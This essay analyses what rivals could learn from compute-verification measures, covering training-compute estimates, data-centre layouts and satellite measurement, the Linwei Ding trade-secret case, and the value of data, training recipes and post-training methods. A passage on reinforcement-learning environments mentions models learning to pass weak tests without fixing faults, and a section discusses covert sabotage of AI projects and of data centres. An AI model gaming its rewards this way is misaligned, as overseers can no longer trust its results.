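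| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute from 6ND | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The compute estimate fell by a factor of four, while the size estimate fell by less than a third. Price and speed narrow the range of plausible sizes for a model, but they give hardly any information about how long the developer trained it. The revised numbers are still guesses, and Anthropic has not confirmed them. Nesov also points out that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶.

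The claim that everyone already knows these numbers is therefore wrong, at least for training compute. Outsiders had roughly the right order of magnitude, but the difference between 3 × 10²⁶ and less than 10²⁶ matters to anyone judging how efficient Anthropic is. However, the test only shows what public estimators knew. An intelligence agency, or a competitor that had hired Anthropic's engineers, might have had better estimates.

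A power meter alone might not have corrected the mistake. In the worked example, the readings were consistent with a more than sixfold range of compute, which is wider than the gap between Nesov's two guesses. A rival could narrow the range by also using the price and speed of the released model, since estimates from those have different sources of error. A declaration of the compute, verified by inspectors, would remove most of the doubt, so the host state has more to lose here from the declaration than from the meter.

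Large developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic thought the figure had some value. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar statement on the same day. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that he accepted that disclosure brought a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

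Anthropic also had something to gain from disclosing the figure. McCandlish used it to argue that regulators should lower their compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, and said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data. A developer that used more compute to get similar results would lose more by publishing its figure. Anthropic's choice is decent evidence that the harm from disclosure is tolerable, but it does not show that the harm would be the same for every developer.

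The disclosure probably matters most to rivals who are some way behind. About 32,000 of the chips in the worked example could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. A government with that many chips might have assumed that a frontier model needed three times as many, and might now decide to try. backslashN worried about this the day after the announcement, because many proposed agreements rely on watching the largest clusters. The government would still need methods as good as Anthropic's to get the same result from 10²⁶ operations, and the compute figure doesn't reveal those methods.

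## What would a rival gain from knowing how a computing cluster is laid out?

The parts of a computing cluster's layout differ a lot in value. For large sites, the location, size, and power and cooling equipment are largely public. Outsiders can also often get a rough chip count from satellite images, which they need for any estimate of training compute. The layout also includes the types of chip, the network that connects them, and the software that divides work among them. The network and its software are engineering know-how, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about them.

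### What outsiders can already see

The largest clusters hold more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogues over 500 systems from public data. Their owners often advertise them. The presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Official announcements quoted in Epoch AI's dataset gave the campus's area (10 square miles) and the planned power of the whole site (5 gigawatts) and of its Stargate UAE cluster (1 gigawatt). In the United States, more detail comes from the air-quality permits that companies usually need to install gas turbines or large backup generators, because the applications describe the machines.

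Some developers disclose their total capacity too. OpenAI published the combined electric power of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on the power each type of chip needs once it is in a server, and assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The result could be wrong if OpenAI bought a different mix, but the power figure came from the company itself.

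These figures go out of date quickly, though a site's address would still be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, today's largest site would have about a quarter of the leader's capacity in 14 months.

### How to measure a data centre from above

China's total capacity is harder to establish. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, point out that several of the country's largest data-centre landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that published estimates of national capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such data and has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities.

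Individual sites are easier to measure. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, estimates how much power the computers on a campus in Inner Mongolia could draw. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around a building limits how much computing can go on inside. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove. They left out one zone because its buildings had few cooling towers. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had much denser cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

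Cottier and Bye then checked whether the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghosting around some of the fans meant that they were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running and expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

Satellite images do not show which chips are inside. For that, the researchers used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after their sale. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100:

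105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

With the older chips, the total is about 81,000, which gives Horinger about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a range of almost a factor of four. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 percent of its capacity, so a foreign ministry could tell that Horinger falls far short of the biggest American site. The ministry would have more trouble judging what Huawei could train there, because a 90-day run on the whole site at 40 percent utilisation could come to anything from 1.1 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

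A power meter would narrow that range because it measures the power the equipment draws, while the satellite method estimates only how much the cooling could handle. The analyst would still have to guess the mix of chips from sales figures. An inspector could remove most of the remaining doubt by counting the chips, but China might not want that if the true number were near 36,000.

Counting chips by type creates another difficulty for China. US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's most powerful chips to Chinese buyers, and an inventory would reveal any that smugglers had brought in, which could lead to prosecutions or tighter controls. A government might have good reason to avoid an inventory, even though the list would hardly help a foreign engineer build anything.

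### The files that Linwei Ding copied

So far, little about a cluster's layout seems worth stealing. The best counterevidence is the case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres.

Starting in May 2022, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. While still at Google, he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software to manage AI clusters. He circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate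 and upgrade it".

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Two concern the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs. These include the chip's instruction sets (the basic commands it can carry out), its internal specifications, and the design and performance of the machines that Google builds around it. Another category covers the software that lets TPUs communicate and allocates them to different jobs. Two more cover machines and software for GPUs, chips that Google buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card and its software. None of the categories consists of model weights, training data or training recipes.

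Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of trade-secret theft and one count of economic espionage for each category. Economic espionage requires intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury found him guilty on all 14 counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

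In August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He saw no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

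Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the prosecution's expert witnesses thought the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years to build. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that Ding had never used or sold them. It had also argued that much of the technology was already in public patents and that its value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

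The point about spending has some force, even though the jury found that the files contained trade secrets. It bears on the rival's ability to use a fact, which is part of the measure of added leakage. A new start-up with a complete TPU design would still need a manufacturer to make the chips and a great deal of money to buy them. It could realise only a small part of the saving, regardless of what Ding told investors.

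Huawei could make much better use of such files. It designs its own AI chips and plans to connect far more of them into a single high-speed system, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). It also wants to improve the software that determines how much of the hardware's capacity its customers can use. Google's engineers have worked on the same problems for years. The TPU's instruction sets would not help much with a different chip, but methods for coordinating thousands of chips could transfer.

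Suppose that better software raised utilisation at Horinger from 30 to 40 percent (both figures are invented). The existing chips would do a third more useful work, as if Huawei had installed another 35,000 910Cs, and the same software could improve its other clusters. Some infrastructure secrets may therefore be worth as much as a good training method, especially to a country that cannot buy all the chips it wants. There is no sign that Huawei received Ding's files, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anybody.

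### Could telemetry reveal this kind of know-how?

A rival could not learn the contents of any of the seven categories from a power meter on the building. At most, the readings might hint at how well the system performs. For example, short dips in power between training steps could mean that the chips spend little time waiting for the network, but a rival would not learn from them how to build such a network.

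Network sensors could reveal more, depending on where they are. A counter on the cables that leave the building records only how much data goes in and out. Counters on every cable between the racks would show which racks exchange data, how much and in what order. A skilled engineer could probably use a few days of such readings to reconstruct much of the wiring plan and get some idea of how the developer divides a model among its chips. That would be a real loss of know-how, because a good division can make training noticeably faster. The readings would not contain the chip's internal design or the code that schedules the work.

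Devices that copy traffic inside the cluster might require the owner to reveal a secret before monitoring starts. TPUs communicate over a link that Google developed, and the indictment lists details of that link in its first category of trade secrets. A Verifier would need at least some of those details to interpret copied TPU traffic. The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues propose largely avoids this problem because it sits at the boundary of the cluster, where it does not have to interpret traffic between chips.

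Inspectors may learn more from the visit to install the sensors than from a simple meter's readings. An inspector who walks between the racks can see how the cables and cooling are arranged, and may recognise the equipment. The host state could reduce this risk by covering the racks or having its own technicians do the work while inspectors watch from a distance. These precautions would cost little compared with the data centre, so the risk is a better reason to manage visits than to refuse a meter on the supply line.

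### Layouts as targets

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if they feared it would give the rival a strategic monopoly. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In this account, a state would first use espionage to learn what to target. It might then turn to covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with weights or training data, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs badly. In dire circumstances, the state might attack openly or threaten assets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult because no one can currently protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Burying the data centres could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars and make it very hard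 to add chips later.

This argument assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that the standoff stays stable only if AI projects are highly visible and vulnerable to sabotage, and that both conditions are hard to predict. They probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for foreign governments to follow the projects' progress and interfere.

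If the objection is right, hiding a cluster could be dangerous for its owner, because a frightened rival might act on a guess. Verified readings could reassure that rival by showing that a site was within agreed limits, but they could also help it choose a target if the agreement broke down. Which effect matters more depends on how likely the host state thinks an attack is. A host that already expects one probably won't be persuaded that the readings would reassure its rival.

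In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. These facilities belonged to Amazon's regional cloud service, so the strikes are weak evidence that states would attack frontier training. They do show that an attacker can do serious damage from the air, which requires knowing where a building is but little about its layout.

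Public sources may already reveal enough about some clusters to plan a missile strike. Cottier and Bye's article, for example, shows which zones at Horinger have the dense cooling that AI chips need and includes pictures of some of the cooling units. Covert sabotage requires facts that satellites can't provide, such as which pumps and transformers have no backup, how the cooling controls connect to outside networks, which hall holds a particular training run, and where the operator keeps saved copies of the model. Those copies matter because a developer with a recent one elsewhere can continue the run on other chips even after losing the building.

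A single power meter would reveal none of these facts, though live readings could show an attacker whether an attack had stopped a run. Separate meters for each hall would also show where the run was. As with training schedules, delaying the readings would remove most of their value to an attacker. If a meter sends its data over a network, hackers might also use the connection to reach the building's other systems. The host state could prevent that by storing the readings on a device with no outside connection and letting inspectors collect them in person.

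The drawings needed to install the meter would be harder to protect. Inspectors have to know about every supply line, generator and battery on the site to be sure that no power bypasses the meter. A complete electrical plan would give a saboteur many of the facts missing from public sources. Delaying its release would not help much, because the wiring may stay the same for years.

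## What are data, training recipes and post-training methods worth?

The value of know-how can be measured in compute. A method that reaches the same capability with half the operations is worth about as much as doubling the cluster. Researchers multiply training compute by the efficiency of the methods to get effective compute. If a developer's methods are twice as efficient as a rival's, its run of 10²⁶ operations is equivalent to a run of 2 × 10²⁶ with the rival's methods. These gains are usually called algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, prefers "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data.

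### How fast the methods improve

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an older estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. They first had to compare models that had taken different tests, because most tests become too easy within a year or two. They assumed that each model has a capability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a slope α:

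score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

The second step separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute:

C = k log F + b

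F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

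The estimate of k is the weak point. The first two LLaMA families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They give a full range of 1 to 50 for k.

Outsiders can also overestimate a model's training compute, F, by a wide margin, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. A fourfold overestimate would make the model's methods look 0.23 points worse on this scale, equivalent to more than nine months of progress.

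Epoch AI lists other problems with the usual estimates. None of these estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute it uses. Some wrongly assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers may also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. The article's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

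MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate: the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A critic replied on LessWrong that most of this result comes from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using much more compute, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

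Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures, which all imply a halving time of six to eight months, measure different things. One measures the cost of running models, not training them. Sixfold a year is a reasonable working figure for training, but the true rate could easily be half or double that.

Kaplan has access to Anthropic's internal figures and also thinks that methods matter a lot. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments,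 synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. Good methods are therefore partly a product of compute, and a rival who steals one doesn't have to run the experiments that produced it.

### What a lead is worth

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a lead of t years is worth a factor of gᵗ in compute. For a lead of six months:

3^0.5 ≈ 1.7

6^0.5 ≈ 2.4

| Yearly gain | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
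|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

The 90-day run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example cost $432 million. A rival whose methods were six months behind would have to spend about $750 million to get the same result if methods improve threefold a year, or about $1.06 billion if they improve sixfold. With the same number of chips, the run would take 156 or 220 days. Stealing the newer methods could therefore save the rival several hundred million dollars on one run, and more on later runs until the methods went out of date.

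The same calculation can convert a compute saving into a lead. A method that halves the compute needed is worth a lead of about seven and a half months if progress is threefold a year, but only about four and a half months if it is sixfold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. If so, a lead of a given length will be worth more compute, but any particular method will stay useful for less time.

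These figures are upper limits on what a thief would gain, because the yearly rate includes progress that developers publish. Suppose that methods improve sixfold a year and that published and secret work contribute equal factors. A rival can use the published work without stealing anything, so stealing six months of secrets would be worth a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.4.

Some of the secret part may also be hard to use elsewhere. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions innovations that suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and the software around them. The estimates above describe the average progress of the field, so they can't show how much any one secret is worth. Looking at data, pretraining and post-training separately helps with that.

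### Filtering, mixing and writing data

Filtering means deciding which text to keep. In 2019, developers commonly collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They now often train a small model to predict which pages will improve a language model, then use it to select pages from across the web.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much progress in data and in model recipes was worth. They chose a public dataset and a public model recipe to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the improvement in data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in model recipes was worth a 3.7-fold increase.

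The gains from data and from the training recipe were mostly independent, and the sum of the two effects explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. A rival could therefore apply a stolen filtering method to its own data and get most of the benefit without also copying the developer's architecture.

There are good reasons not to apply the factor of 12 to frontier models. A run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times larger than the ones in the experiment. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large model may learn more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Both studies used only public datasets, so the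 results show what this kind of know-how can be worth, but not how far ahead any company's private filters are.

A filter may also be fairly easy to rediscover. Patel and Han quote the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error. A rival with capable AI agents and spare chips might then need only weeks to find a good filter, so stealing one would save less.

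The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text in the training data, such as web pages, code and mathematics. It can be as short as a list of percentages, which makes it easy to leak. But the best mixture depends on what the developer wants the model to do. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on a 2020 dataset called the Pile did much worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based one. The Pile includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, which probably did little to help small models answer multiple-choice questions in plain English. A rival that wanted a translation model might get similarly poor results if it copied a mixture designed for a coding assistant.

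One use of synthetic data (text written by a model) is distillation, which some developers accuse their rivals of doing without permission. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so only someone who already has a good model to learn from can make this saving.

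Methods for producing synthetic data may become more valuable as developers run short of good human text. According to the slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), mixture-of-experts models need even more data than ordinary ones, and repeating the same text more than about twice harms them more. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, so their factor of 12 leaves out what could be one of the most valuable kinds of data know-how.

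### Reinforcement-learning environments

Post-training uses a different kind of data, such as reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment consists of a task, a place to attempt it and a way of scoring the result. For example, one might contain a copy of a program with a bug, a simulated computer on which the model can edit the code, and hidden tests that check whether the bug is fixed.

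Good environments take a lot of work to build. If the tests are too weak, the model may learn to pass them without fixing the fault. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and that intensive training can amplify bad behaviour if even one has a flawed reward. He connected some recent incidents to faulty environments. A thief who copied the whole collection would also copy its flaws, and might not know which environments the developer had stopped trusting.

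Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, and that the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. This spending gives some idea of demand, but a current market price is better evidence of value than a developer's past spending, because it is what a rival would have to pay today. The price also sets a rough limit on what the rival could save by stealing. If a supplier would sell the rival an equally good environment for $50,000 (an invented figure), stealing one saves $50,000 and the delivery time.

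Environments transfer well between models because the task and the tests do not depend on which model attempts them. But the model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally, or training has no successes to reinforce. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning started working partly because pretrained models had become capable enough to earn some reward from the start. A rival with a weak base model would therefore gain much less from the same environments.

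It is unclear how long a large collection of data would stay valuable. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the argument that AI will need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. If so, a company's records of real work could be among its most durable secrets. But Forethought doubts that the need for data would stop AI progress from accelerating. If developers can find ways around that need, their rivals can too, and the records would be less valuable.

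### What a full pretraining recipe contains

A published idea is only a small part of a recipe. The idea behind a mixture-of-experts model can be explained in a paragraph. To train one, a developer has to decide how many experts to use, how to divide tokens evenly among them, how to set the parameters' starting values, and how large an adjustment to make at each stage of training. The developer also needs software that can run the training on thousands of chips, and a plan for what to do when the model's error suddenly jumps.

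Patel and Han ran into this problem even with public recipes and small models. Their results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They had to test several learning rates at five combinations of model size and data before they could estimate good settings for the rest. Their version of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, became unstable when they trained it on the Pile.

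The choices also interact. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time to measure what each was worth. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the combined improvements produced only a 7.9-fold gain. A rival that already has many good methods may therefore gain less from adding another than the developer's own tests suggest.

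A few short rules are worth much more than the average detail. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and others published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. It favoured larger models too strongly, partly because it was based on small experiments. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching from the old rule to the new one made a developer's training 3.7 times as efficient.

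At threefold a year, a factor of 3.7 is about 14 months of progress, and anyone could have explained the correction in one sentence. DeepMind published it, so it is no longer valuable as a secret, but a similar discovery today would be worth protecting and very hard to keep secret.

Compute savings are also only part of a recipe's value. Patel and Han think better model recipes mainly helped by making larger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. A fix may save no compute in a small experiment, but a rival without it could lose weeks of a large run. Estimates of training efficiency also leave out savings from methods that make a model cheaper to serve to customers.

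### Better models from the same pretraining

The clearest evidence for the value of post-training comes from Anthropic. Its article gives each model's pretraining loss, which is the error in predicting text before post-training begins, and its score on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests using the same general approach as Ho and colleagues. 机器之心 lists the figures for three Claude models from June 2024 to February 2025, along with some for OpenAI's models:

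| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measures loss, a model's error in predicting text, on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Within each company, differences in loss do not explain these models' differences in score. The three Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

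Ho and colleagues' scale makes it possible to express the Sonnet gain in compute. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.22, a difference of 0.41:

exp(0.41 / 0.168) ≈ 11

By this estimate, Anthropic would have needed about 11 times the compute to get the same improvement from pretraining alone. Using the highest and lowest values of k from the LLaMA families gives a range of about 8 to 30 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

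Part of that gain came from using more compute rather than from know-how. The calculation leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also use up to 64,000 tokens to think about each problem in these tests, which makes it more expensive to run. A rival that stole the methods would still have to pay for both kinds of compute.

OpenAI appears to have relied on post-training for even longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, though that does not prove they caused it.

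Anthropic's choices about what to disclose suggest that it values its methods more than its compute totals. It has published its loss curve and an upper limit on the training compute of most of its 2026 models. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence because it could help other developers go faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also quotes a statement in which Anthropic called the details of the advance behind its Mythos Preview model "research-sensitive".

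### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models also offer a test of how much a rival gains just from learning that something works. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it made the model.

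The central method turned out to be fairly simple. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning because they led to more correct answers. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked well: training a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and searching through many possible next steps. OpenAI's announcement had not ruled out either approach, but someone with OpenAI's full recipe could have skipped both.

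This evidence suggests that knowing reasoning models worked was enough for a capable rival to catch up with o1 in a few months. A four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute if a year of progress is equivalent to a threefold increase, or 1.8 times as much if it is equivalent to a sixfold increase. Secrecy could not have protected much of that lead, because the idea was visible in the product.

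However, DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. It already had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, and in early 2024 it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. It might have built a reasoning model at about the same time without any hint from OpenAI. R1 also matched a model that OpenAI was already replacing, since OpenAI had announced o3 the month before.

Other developers may have taken longer to get the full benefit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or so later. Anthropic had plenty of talent and compute and knew the approach worked, so a delay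 that long would mean the details were hard to work out.

A common alternative explanation is that Anthropic sped up because its own coding agents had begun to help with the research. If so, the delay is weak evidence of how fast methods spread. Either way, the two companies' experiences are compatible, because a rival can copy the basic idea within months and still take much longer to build the environments and software that make it work at large scale.

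### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's success led many people to conclude that frontier models had become cheap to copy. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million.

The $5.6 million figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster and the later reinforcement learning that produced R1. A company with $5.6 million but none of DeepSeek's know-how could not have trained the same model.

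A rival who stole the recipe could avoid many of the missing costs. Suppose that the experiments used five times as much compute as the final run (an invented ratio). The developer would have spent about $33 million on compute in total, and a rival with the complete recipe could skip $28 million of it. A low final cost makes the recipe more dangerous to lose, because more rivals can afford to use it.

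### Why a rival may gain less

Some methods may be valuable only to developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of language model, at several scales. They then extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. About 88 percent of that gain, in multiplicative terms, came from the transformer and the corrected rule for dividing compute, whose benefits both grow with scale. The other changes they tested together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

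According to Epoch AI's figures from the same study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage of a new secret method grew with scale at that rate, and the method made a developer using 10²⁶ operations 10 times as efficient, it would make a rival using 10²⁵ only about 3.8 times as efficient. A country with few chips would therefore lose part of the benefit even if it obtained every detail of the method.

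That is an extreme case. Most of the smaller improvements in the study worked about equally well at every scale the researchers tested. The experiments with LSTMs also stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating from there to 10²³. Davidson adds that companies probably measure their progress over a few months, during which their compute changes little, so scale should not inflate their own estimates much. The same reasoning applies to a six-month lead, at least between rivals with clusters of similar size.

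*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern: developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If so, a state with less compute could look for methods that suit smaller runs, and the leaders' secrets would be less useful to it than its own research.

Tacit knowledge also limits what a thief can use. It is the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument about its role in nuclear weapons. Designers they interviewed at American weapons laboratories said that calculations and tests left many questions to be answered from experience. They also pointed out that countries with good information about earlier bombs still found it difficult to build their own. The Soviet Union received a detailed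 description of the Nagasaki bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but did not test its copy until 1949.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and produce plutonium, which took years. Similarly, an AI rival with a perfect recipe may still have to wait for chips. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex. Germany quickly built its own version of Britain's Dreadnought battleship before the First World War, but China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber-espionage.

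An AI recipe should be easier to copy than a fighter aircraft because most of it is software. The code contains every setting exactly, including those whose purpose the engineers have forgotten, and copying it takes no machine tools or special alloys. If a company keeps records as full as the Laguna developer's, a thief who took the code, the data and the complete history of past runs might reproduce the recipe nearly as well as a colleague from another team.

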